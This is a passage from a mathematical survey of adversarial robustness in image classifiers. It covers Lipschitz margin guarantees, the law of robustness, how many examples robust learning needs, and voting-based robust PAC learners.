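Even when the bias points towards the most robust solution, training may take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied perhaps the smallest case possible: two training points on a line, at −1 and 1 with opposite labels, and a network with two ReLU units,

Φ(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

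The best boundary is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points, and both gradient flow and gradient descent converge to it. Late in training, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant set by the initial weights, which is almost never zero. The denominator grows only like ln(t), where t is the number of steps, because the updates shrink exponentially as the outputs grow. The boundary's distance from 0 therefore shrinks like 1/ln(t).

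If the numerator is 1, the step size is 0.05 and the denominator is exactly ln(0.05t), the boundary comes within 0.1 of the optimum after about 440,000 steps and within 0.01 after about 5 × 10⁴⁴. In simulations with a standard random initialisation, the numerator settled at 1 or more in over 10% of the runs that learned the task. The boundary started exactly at 0 in these runs, because the initial thresholds were zero, and training first moved it away.

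Smorodinsky and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that larger networks converge faster. But a boundary that is off by 0.1 still leaves 90% of the best possible margin, so slow convergence alone cannot explain why some networks fail at a small fraction of the distance they could withstand. It matters more as a reason to be cautious about theorems that describe infinite training time. Vardi and colleagues had to keep raising the learning rate and train until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰ to approach the limit their theorem describes.

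### How far two-layer results reach

The theorems show that training alone can cause vulnerability. In the cluster model, the classes are far apart, there are enough examples, and the network can be arbitrarily wide. The trained network classifies new inputs almost perfectly but is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. Neither the shape of the data nor a lack of capacity can by itself explain this vulnerability.

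It is less certain how much of the vulnerability of image classifiers these results explain. In the cluster model, the best classifier withstands perturbations √(k/2) times as large as the trained one does, where k is the number of clusters. This factor is 2.2 for 10 clusters and 7 for 100, but the number of clusters in a set of photographs is not known. Large networks also have many layers, and engineers often train them with algorithms other than plain gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margin maximisation for two of these algorithms, with the size of the parameters measured in other norms. A different norm may favour different solutions, so the robustness results do not automatically apply to these algorithms.

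Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in deeper networks. On data with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal found that a four-layer ReLU network, a network with a different standard activation, and a linear classifier were all far from optimally robust. Only the pReLU network came close to the limit.

The evidence from real images is more mixed. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to classify MNIST digits as even or odd, where each digit could serve as a cluster. Robustness rose with p, as did clean accuracy, slightly. They saw a similar pattern when they trained pReLU networks on features from a pretrained ResNet152, with 256 kinds of object grouped into 10 classes. But the theory requires units to learn individual digits, and the units in the MNIST networks did not. Min and Vidal suspect that pReLU helps there because it keeps the hidden representations more varied,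 an effect their theorems do not cover.

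## Lipschitz constants, margins and the law of robustness

A network resists small changes to an image if its class scores change slowly as the image changes and the correct class leads by a large enough margin. This condition makes it possible to prove robustness without running an attack. It also leads to a theorem about how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly.

### The margin guarantee

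A function is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than Lr. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. Suppose every class score of a network is L-Lipschitz and the top score leads the others by at least m at some image. A perturbation of length r lowers the top score by at most Lr and raises any other score by at most Lr, so the lead is still at least m − 2Lr. The label therefore cannot change as long as

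r < m/(2L).

If L = 2 and the lead is 3, no change shorter than 0.75 in ℓ2 norm can alter the label, which covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, so guaranteeing the label against that attacker would require a lead of about 7.

Rescaling the scores changes both the lead and the Lipschitz constant but doesn't change any decision, so only the ratio of the two matters. The Lipschitz constant of the scores alone therefore gives no information about the decision boundary, as von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness*.

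### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. The norm of a layer's weight matrix is the most that the layer can stretch any vector, and ReLU units never increase distances, so the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layer norms. This bound is often much larger than the true constant, because reaching it would require each layer to pass on the direction that the next one stretches most, with all the necessary units active.

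A network constructed by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, shows how large the error can be. Their data are n random points xᵢ of length 1 with labels yᵢ of plus or minus 1, and the network has one ReLU unit per point:

f(x) = Σ 10·yᵢ·max(0, xᵢ·x − 0.9).

At its own training point, each unit contributes 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1 times the label, so the network fits every example. Random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so no input of length 1 activates more than one unit, and the slope never exceeds 10. But for 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, the first layer has a norm of at least √(50,000/3,072) ≈ 4.0, and the second has a norm of 10 × √50,000 ≈ 2,236. The product of these norms is at least about 9,000, so the robustness radius it guarantees is at least about 900 times smaller than the radius guaranteed by the true maximum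 slope.

Measuring gradients at sample points can underestimate the Lipschitz constant, because the function may be steeper elsewhere. The result also depends on which points are sampled. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images. Some methods, such as CLEVER, estimate the Lipschitz constant only near a given image. This local constant is more relevant to an attack on that image than the global constant, but an estimate of it does not prove that the network is robust there.

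Von Berg and colleagues studied the average distance from an image to the decision boundary. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance grew with network width and correlated with test accuracy, while measures based on weight norms were largely uninformative.

### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

Another approach is to keep the norm of every layer at or below 1, which makes the network 1-Lipschitz. If the top class then leads the runner-up by a score of m, no ℓ2 change shorter than m/2 can change the label. Parseval networks, mentioned in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), are an early example.

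In principle, being 1-Lipschitz does not restrict which labels a classifier can give. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, consider two classes A and B whose members are always at least 2ε apart. Let d(x, A) be the distance from x to the nearest member of A. The function

f(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A)) / (d(x, A) + d(x, B))

has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/ε, and its sign is correct everywhere closer than ε to the data. Multiplying f by ε makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any label. No classifier can protect both classes much better, because the safe distances around two images with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between them.

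However, limiting every layer is stricter than limiting the whole network. A ReLU network can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The slope of |x| never exceeds 1, but each of the two layers has a norm of √2. Scaling both layers down to a norm of 1 leaves |x|/2, and ten consecutive blocks like this reduce the slope to 1/1,024. The scores then hardly differ between classes, and the guarantee becomes useless. Some designs therefore replace ReLU with an operation that sorts pairs of numbers. Sorting x/√2 and −x/√2 gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a final layer of norm 1 can combine these into |x|.

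Even a well-designed 1-Lipschitz network is only guaranteed to be robust to the extent that its margins are large, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the next highest score. The Lipschitz constraint alone does not produce large margins, since a network that gives every image the same scores also satisfies it. The guarantee is for ℓ2 changes, so covering the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires a margin of about 3.5.

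### The law of robustness

The network with one unit per training point is smooth but very large. Without the demand for smoothness, about n/d neurons are enough to fit n random labels in d dimensions, since each neuron has about d adjustable weights. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that the extra size is unavoidable. In their conjecture, every two-layer network with k neurons that fits such data has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

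√(n/k).

For n examples in d dimensions, the conjectured lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is √d with n/d neurons, and it falls to a constant only when there is about one neuron per example. In experiments with small networks trained on random data, the largest gradient recorded at several random points stayed roughly the same as d grew when the network had n neurons, but rose in proportion to √d when it had 10n/d. The conjecture was proved for n about as large as d. For larger n, a weaker version was proved, which replaces the Lipschitz constant with an estimate based on the norm of the weight matrix.

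Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general theorem under three assumptions:

- The model has p parameters, none of them larger than a polynomial in n and d, and its output changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, satisfy isoperimetry. For any L-Lipschitz function, the probability of an output more than t away from its average is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. A mixture of several such distributions also qualifies.
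- The labels are noisy, so even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error of σ² > 0.

If the model's training error is below σ² by a fixed amount, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer network with k neurons has about kd parameters, which gives back √(n/k).

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, a smooth fit needs about nd ≈ 154 million parameters, ignoring constants. A model with about 1.5 million parameters, a hundredth as many, must have a Lipschitz constant at least ten times that of the smooth fit. Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the trade-off is essentially the best possible for random points. Projecting the points to p/n dimensions and placing a smooth bump at each one fits the labels with about p parameters and a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p).

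### Why small models cannot be smooth

The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are random, plus or minus 1, and the model has to fit them exactly:

1. Choose one L-Lipschitz function before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, its outputs mostly lie within about L/√d of their average. The average is at least 1 away from either +1 or −1, so the function reaches that value with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
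2. Roughly half of the n examples carry that label. They are independent, so the probability of fitting all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. For N functions chosen in advance, the probability that at least one fits the data is at most N·exp(−nd/L²).
4. A model with p parameters contains infinitely many functions, but a finite grid of parameter settings approximates all of them. If each parameter takes a limited number of values, ln N is about p times a logarithm.

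A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², or equivalently, L is at least about √(nd/p). The full proof replaces exact fitting with the weaker requirement that the model's outputs correlate with the label noise.

Step 4 uses the limit on parameter size. Without this limit, a single enormous parameter could index a list of smooth functions, one for every possible labelling. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that breaks the law this way, although its activation function is so complicated that they could not write it down explicitly. Distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one, does not avoid the law, because the bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the large network.

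*A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer networks with ReLU or any other piecewise-linear activation. This proves the 2020 conjecture for such networks up to one logarithmic factor. A grid cannot cover arbitrarily large weights, so Shmalo used a grid over the functions themselves. After units that share a crease are merged, each crease has a point where no other unit switches on or off. The slope there jumps by exactly the coefficient of that crease. The slope of an L-Lipschitz function can jump by at most 2L, so every coefficient is at most about 2L, however large the original weights were.

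The result is close to optimal for large networks, since Shmalo also constructed a network with 2n units that fits well-separated points with a Lipschitz constant below 5. The proof does not work for smooth activations, because two units with huge opposite weights can nearly cancel each other without leaving a crease. For smooth activations, Shmalo proved the conjecture only for very narrow networks.

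### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, and called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer directions, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The 3 million figure is within the law's range, but the jump came at fewer parameters than the law requires, closer to the 60,000 given by the older rule of one parameter per example. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness.

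For ImageNet, with 14 million images of about 200,000 pixel values each, they assumed an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than that. This gives an estimate of 10 billion to 100 billion parameters for a robust network, compared with 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. They suggested that the lack of robust ImageNet models might simply be due to the networks being too small.

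That forecast depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions for ImageNet, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They note that a tightly packed surface can behave as if it had more dimensions than it does, so 40 may be too low.

### How much the data matter

The factor of d in the law comes from assuming isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption and proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. Under this bound, smooth fitting might take only about n parameters, no more than fitting alone. They also proved a lower bound of order n^(1/d) for models of any size, but n^(1/d) is only 1.0035 when n = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

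Log-concave distributions lie between these cases. They have a single peak, and their tails can be as heavy as those of an exponential distribution, which is too heavy for isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) proved that the original bound still holds for them, apart from a small logarithmic loss, if Q ≤ 61n, where Q is roughly the number of parameters times a logarithm.

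This condition excludes the most interesting case, because a model with nd parameters violates it whenever d is large. Peter's bound for larger models is of order √d · n/(n + Q), which falls to a constant when Q is about n√d. For CIFAR-10, n√d is about 2.8 million, whereas nd is about 154 million. A better proof could not strengthen this bound in general, because Peter constructed log-concave data and very large models for which it is essentially exact. How much larger a model must be to be smooth therefore depends heavily on the tails of the data, and nobody has established what those tails are like for photographs.

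### From smooth scores to robust labels

The original law is about regression, where the output is a number. Classifiers output labels, so von Berg and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance to the decision boundary. Under isoperimetry, a classifier that fits noisy training labels better than the best classifier of its kind could fit new ones has an average distance of at most about

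√(p/(nd)),

or about 1/√d if that is larger. Here p is the logarithm of the number of available classifiers, which plays the part of the parameter count. With p = n, the average distance is about 1/55 of an image's length for d = 3,072. They proved a similar result for networks with continuous parameters, using the lead in score divided by the Lipschitz constant.

More and colleagues asked what the law implies for robust performance on new data. Suppose a model has a clean training error R, measured as mean squared error, and an attacker may move inputs by a distance ρ. The outputs then change by at most Lρ, so the robust training error is at most

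(√R + Lρ)².

On new data, no model can have an error below the noise level σ². If σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.09, while the robust test error is at least 0.25. A smooth model that has fitted the noise thus looks robust on its training set but does much worse on new data. The paper's general lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is again of order n^(1/d), so it rules out almost nothing for images. Its bound for functions with small loss also depends on ρ.

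### What the law does not show

The law assumes label noise. Without it, a small smooth model might fit the data perfectly, as a linear classifier did in Tanay and Griffin's problem with black and white half-images. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard part of a task as noise, for instance the few per cent of MNIST digits that a reasonably good model gets wrong, but this interpretation is not part of the theorem. The law also does not apply to a model whose training stops before it starts to fit the noise.

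The original law bounds only the Lipschitz constant, which is the function's steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so a large Lipschitz constant does not necessarily mean that typical inputs are close to the boundary. Von Berg and colleagues' version avoids this problem by bounding an average distance.

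A large model can also have a much larger Lipschitz constant than the law requires. A ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so for CIFAR-10 the formula gives a Lipschitz constant of at least √(154/11) ≈ 3.7. If the constant were 3.7 and inputs had length 1, changing an output from 1 to 0 would take a perturbation at least 27% as long as the image. Attacks on ordinary networks succeed with less than 2%. The constants and logarithms in the theorem would only lower the bound of 3.7, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain why these networks are so fragile.

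Peter describes a theoretical result by Bombari and others (2023) on random-feature models, which train only the last layer of a network and leave the rest random. In their setting, these models remain non-robust at every size, while another type of model becomes robust once it has about nd parameters. The cluster theorems in the previous section similarly show that gradient training can leave networks of any width non-robust even though robust solutions exist.

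### The size needed for new inputs

A network needs relatively few parameters to fit a finite training set robustly. Li and colleagues proved that about Nd parameters are enough to label N training examples of dimension d correctly under every perturbation shorter than a quarter of the distance between the classes. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) shows that the number needed rises with the length of the perturbations. When they are very short compared with the distance between classes, it is of order √N, the same as for ordinary memorisation. These results are consistent with the law of robustness, because a network can keep its label constant close to each example and still change steeply between examples.

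Robustness on new inputs can require a far larger network. Li and colleagues constructed data in which all coordinates but the last place a point on a grid, and the last is slightly above or below one half, depending on the label. A linear classifier that checks the last coordinate is always right, but a tiny perturbation can erase that difference. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the grid position, and if the labels follow no pattern, it has to store the label of every position. With 5 possible values in each of 10 coordinates, there are about 10 million labels to store, and with 20 coordinates there are about 95 trillion. Li and colleagues proved that keeping the robust error below some constant requires a network whose size is exponential in the input dimension d. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential in the dimension of the surface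 instead.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, had used the same idea with a label that one coordinate reveals through a weak signal, which a small perturbation can erase. An ordinary classifier can use that coordinate, but a robust one has to compute the label from the rest of the input, which takes exponential time.

In Nakkiran's other example, robust classification needs only a little extra complexity. Each coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 100,000 coordinates, their sum is typically about 2,000 times the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so the sign of the sum almost always predicts the label correctly. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000 and defeat this classifier. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier is robust here,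 but rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before summing undoes the attack.

The law of robustness assumes label noise, but these examples have none, so a robust classifier may have to be more complex even when the labels are perfectly predictable. However, the exponential cases rely on labels that follow no simple rule once the fragile clue is gone. That is probably not true of photographs, since people recognise objects without depending on such clues. Nakkiran takes human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist, and by the same reasoning, a system the size of a brain is large enough to be robust.

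## How many training examples robust learning needs

A network large enough to be robust can still fail if it is trained on too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that even in a very simple setting, robustness can require far more examples than accuracy, whatever the model or training method.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

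The paper's main setting has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input is yθ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, where θ is an unknown d-dimensional vector of length √d. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results into a weight vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w·x.

Averaging n examples leaves noise of size σ/√n in each coordinate of w. If we rescale w to length 1, the score of a new example from class +1 has a standard deviation of σ and an average of about

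√d / √(1 + σ²/n).

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower this score by ε‖w‖₁, which is about 0.8·ε√d when w is mostly noise.

Suppose d = 3,072, σ = 5, ε = 0.5, and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. With one training example, the average score is 10.9, more than two standard deviations above zero, so clean accuracy is 98.5%. But the attacker can lower the score by 22, so robust accuracy is about 1%. Averaging 5 examples raises robust accuracy to about 54%, 10 examples to 93% and 20 examples to 99.8%. A robust classifier exists, since w = θ withstands practically every attack, but one example is too few to estimate θ accurately enough.

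In higher dimensions, one example is still just enough for clean accuracy if σ grows like d^(1/4), because the ratio of the average score to the noise is about √d/σ², which then stays constant. But the attacker's contribution grows like √d, and the average score keeps up only if n grows in proportion to ε²σ², which here is proportional to ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learner can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, every learner has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is hardly better than guessing. The argument treats the entries of θ as random draws from a standard normal distribution:

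1. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is some vector μ, which the attacker can compute too.
2. Given those examples, a new positive input is Gaussian around μ, and a new negative input is Gaussian around −μ with the same spread.
3. If no entry of μ is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong half the time.

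The entries of μ have a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest is about √(2 ln d) times that, which explains the logarithm. The attacker's single perturbation per class works against every classifier, so this setting also reproduces universal perturbations and transfer. The bound is numerically weak. In the example with d = 3,072, the largest entry of μ already exceeds 0.5 after one training example, so the theorem doesn't rule out robust learning from one example, although simple averaging needs more than ten.

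### A distribution without the extra cost

Their second setting is like Nakkiran's example with 100,000 coordinates of +1 or −1, except that the learner has to find out which sign each coordinate usually takes in each class. One example is again enough for high clean accuracy. A linear classifier needs on the order of √d examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor. But if the classifier rounds the coordinates first, as Nakkiran's does, one example is enough for robustness at any ℓ∞ budget below 1. Two distributions can therefore be equally easy to classify but need very different amounts of data for robustness.

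MNIST resembles this second setting, since most of its pixels are almost black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. The same change made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

### Robust on training images but not on test images

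Schmidt and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Under PGD attack, it classified nearly all its training images correctly, but only 47% of test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalise was in robustness. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with only a small gap between training and test images.

If a network can be robust on 50,000 photographs, its architecture can represent robust behaviour at least near those photographs. A different training method might generalise better from the same images, so this does not show that more data is needed.

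Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on random subsets of each dataset. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer images than robust accuracy did.

In 2020 Rice and others described robust overfitting, in which continued adversarial training keeps lowering the loss on perturbed training images but worsens performance on perturbed test images. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, cite it as one sign that theories of ordinary learning don't carry over directly to robust learning. The natural precaution is to monitor robust accuracy on held-out images during training and keep the version of the network with the highest accuracy.

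### What extra images achieve

Labelling more images is expensive, but robustness mostly asks that a network's answer stay the same around each image, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used this idea in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Let it assign labels to a large set of unlabelled images.
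3. Train a new network to be robust on both sets together.

The first network, which guesses labels for the unlabelled examples, has to be accurate but not robust, so it can be trained with few labels. In the Gaussian setting of Schmidt and colleagues, where the two classes have means θ and −θ, this procedure provably needs only as many labels as ordinary learning. The number of unlabelled examples it needs is within a constant factor of the number of labelled examples that fully labelled robust learning would take. Because the guessed labels are right more often than wrong, multiplying each example by its guessed label and averaging the results cancels the noise and still gives a vector that points along θ.

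For CIFAR-10, "Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" selected 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5% under the strongest attack tried, compared with 55.4% for TRADES, a leading variant of adversarial training that used only the labelled images. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% against 84.9%. Certified ℓ2 accuracy rose by 5% over the paper's fully supervised baseline.

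Labels contributed little to these gains. On SVHN, adding 531,000 unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by 4% to 10%, and restoring their true labels added at most another 1%. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found a similar result on CIFAR-10. Adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled images.

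Extra data does not improve robustness under ordinary training. When Carmon and colleagues used the same additional images without robust training, clean accuracy reached 96.4% but robust accuracy was 0%. Stutz and colleagues had seen the same pattern on artificial letters. The extra data must also be relevant. In the Gaussian setting, if only a tenth of the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the procedure needs ten times as many relevant inputs as it would if there were no irrelevant ones.

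Images from generative models can also serve as extra training data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* that earlier work found adversarial training benefits substantially from high-quality synthetic images, while low-quality ones limit the gains from larger datasets.

Zimmerli and colleagues themselves compared 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often an altered image fooled a model that had classified the original correctly. The average success rate, in per cent, roughly followed

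55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images).

By this formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, an 18,000-fold increase, lowers the success rate only from about 36% to 23%. Even this small effect may not come from the data, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. In a fit that included both factors, ten times more data lowered the success rate by 0.46 percentage points and ten times more parameters lowered it by 12.5. The selection of images seemed to matter too. The best model, DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully chosen images and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many.

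These results concern a different kind of robustness from the one Carmon and colleagues measured. The alterations were visible, such as overlaid geometric patterns, colour shifts and changes of artistic style, and none used the model's gradients. None of the 36 models had been adversarially trained. The study therefore suggests that a large amount of data alone won't make ordinary models robust to visible changes, but it provides no estimate of how much more data adversarial training needs.

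### Guarantees for every distribution

The Gaussian theorem concerns one family of distributions. Learning theorists usually ask how many examples are enough for *any* distribution, when the learner is compared with the best classifier in a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers. This framework is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In the robust version, an attacker may replace each input x with anything in a known set U(x), such as all images within the budget. In the *realisable* case, some classifier in the class has zero robust error, and the learner must, with high probability, output a classifier with robust error at most η. In the *agnostic* case, the class may contain no classifier with zero robust error, so the learner must, with high probability, come within η of the lowest robust error in the class.

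Without an attacker, the number of training examples needed depends on the VC dimension V, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes from t upwards" on a line have V = 1, because no such rule can label one point "yes" and a point further right "no". Linear classifiers with a threshold of zero in 3,072 dimensions have V = 3,072. Ordinary learning takes on the order of V/η examples in the realisable case and V/η² in the agnostic case. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors nearly achieves these rates.

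The robust counterpart of that rule is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which picks the classifier for which an attacker can cause the fewest training examples to be misclassified. Adversarial training approximates RERM in practice. RERM is a *proper* learner, which means it always outputs a classifier from the class. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote.

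### A class that defeats every proper learner

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that RERM can fail completely, even with V = 1. Suppose there are 300 points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Each classifier in the class answers −1 at 100 single inputs, called "holes", and +1 everywhere else, including at all 300 points. Each of its holes is near a different one of the 300 points. The class has one classifier for every choice of 100 points, and no two classifiers share a hole.

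The VC dimension is 1 because of the last condition. To label two inputs in every possible way, the class would have to contain one classifier that outputs −1 on both and another that outputs −1 on only the first. The first input would then be a hole of two classifiers, which the condition rules out.

Now suppose the data come from 200 of the 300 points, all with the label +1, and the learner sees 100 examples. The classifier with its holes near the other 100 points is perfectly robust. The learner can avoid holes near the points it has seen, but it can't tell which of the remaining 200 or more belong to the distribution. A proper learner has to choose a classifier with 100 holes, and on average at least 50 of them are near points in the distribution. Its expected robust error is therefore at least 25%, although every classifier in the class has an ordinary error of zero. Montasser and colleagues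 combined such constructions for every sample size into a single class, still with V = 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

An improper learner can classify all 300 points robustly by taking a majority vote among any three different classifiers. The vote is +1 on every input, because no input is a hole of more than one of them.

Montasser and colleagues proved that for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, some improper learner succeeds. Their learner combines many RERMs by boosting, a method that trains classifiers one after another with emphasis on earlier mistakes. In the realisable case it needs at most V·V*/η examples, up to logarithmic factors. Here V* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. V* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, so the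 bound is exponential in V in the worst case, but for linear classifiers V* is only about as large as V.

Digital images have finitely many possible perturbations, which weakens the negative result but doesn't remove it. If each input has at most k allowed perturbations, roughly V·log k/η examples are enough for a single RERM, and some dependence on log k is unavoidable for proper learners. With 17 possible values for each of 3,072 intensities, the natural logarithm of k is about 8,700, so this guarantee requires thousands of times more examples than the one for ordinary learning.

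The number of examples robust learning truly needs remained an open question for seven years. In 2022, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro characterised exactly which combinations of class and perturbation sets are learnable, using a one-inclusion graph, which links datasets that differ in a single example. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, point out that this graph can be infinite and that a simpler characterisation was still missing. They avoided the exponential bound by relaxing the goal. Their learner has to withstand perturbations of length r but is compared only with classifiers that withstand slightly longer ones. It runs RERM once and then gives each input the majority label of its surroundings. The number of examples it needs is proportional to V but also depends on the dimension of the input.

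### Voting removes the extra cost

Two papers independently settled the original question in 2026. In August, Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that on the order of V/η examples are enough in the realisable case, as in ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the same result in September, and also matched the ordinary rate of V/η² in the agnostic case, where Montasser's bound has an extra logarithmic factor. Nobody can improve on these rates in general, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything.

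Both learners run RERM on many random subsamples of the training data and take a majority vote at each input, a variant of bagging. Voting helps because, although each resulting classifier may fail on some perturbation of a new example, the attacker must find a single perturbation on which at least half of them fail.

Hanneke and Shaeiri give a short proof for the realisable case. They take m training examples and run RERM on each of the 2^m subsets. To test the vote on example i, they let only the classifiers from subsets without that example vote, and check whether an attacker can fool them. Let q be the number of examples for which the attacker succeeds, and for each of these fix one successful perturbation zᵢ. They show that q is at most 60V, however large m is.

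1. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of their classifiers are wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers are wrong there, and on average a classifier is wrong at no fewer than q/4 of the q perturbed inputs.
2. At least one classifier in 16 is therefore wrong at q/5 or more of them. If fewer were, the average would be below q/4 even if each of those classifiers were wrong at all q.
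3. On q fixed inputs, a class of VC dimension V can produce at most (2.72·q/V)^V different patterns of errors when q is at least V. This is Sauer's lemma. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must then come from a share of at least 1/(16·(2.72·q/V)^V) of all subsets.
4. A classifier that trained on example i is correct at zᵢ, because RERM in the realisable case leaves no training example open to attack. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all of the q/5 or more examples where the errors occur. Only a share of at most 2^(−q/5) of subsets does so.
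5. Steps 3 and 4 together require 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(2.72·q/V)^V.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only like a power of q, so q cannot be large. For V = 1 and q = 60, the inequality would require 4,096 to be at most about 2,600. It also fails at q = 60V for every larger V.

A new example is statistically equivalent to a training example the learner left out, so the expected robust error of the vote is at most about 60V/m, and 6,000V examples bring it down to about 1%. For a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train such votes on successively longer initial parts of the data and combine their predictions by another vote.

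Step 3 depends on each zᵢ being the same for all classifiers. If every classifier could fail at its own perturbation, the VC dimension would no longer limit the number of error patterns. This is why proper learners fail on the class with 100 holes per classifier, which can produce any choice of 100 non-robust points even though V = 1.

### How many classifiers have to vote

Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection is enough. Montasser's learner needs a number of RERM runs proportional to V*, plus a term for the desired confidence. He also proved that this cannot be improved in general. For every V, there are classes with V* = 2^(V+1) − 1 for which any learner that runs RERM fewer than V* times has a robust error above 20% with a probability of at least one third, no matter how many training examples it has. For V = 10, that means at least 2,047 runs.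 In ordinary learning, a vote among three classifiers can achieve the optimal rate.

The lower bound applies to learners that know the class only through the classifiers RERM returns. In Montasser's construction, whenever the learner has fewer than V* of these, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels that no returned classifier distinguishes, so the learner has to guess. More examples don't help, because the construction contains so many classifiers that RERM is unlikely to return the robust one. For many natural classes V* is far smaller than the exponential maximum, and for feed-forward networks with threshold units it is at most a power of V. The next section covers how long each RERM run takes.

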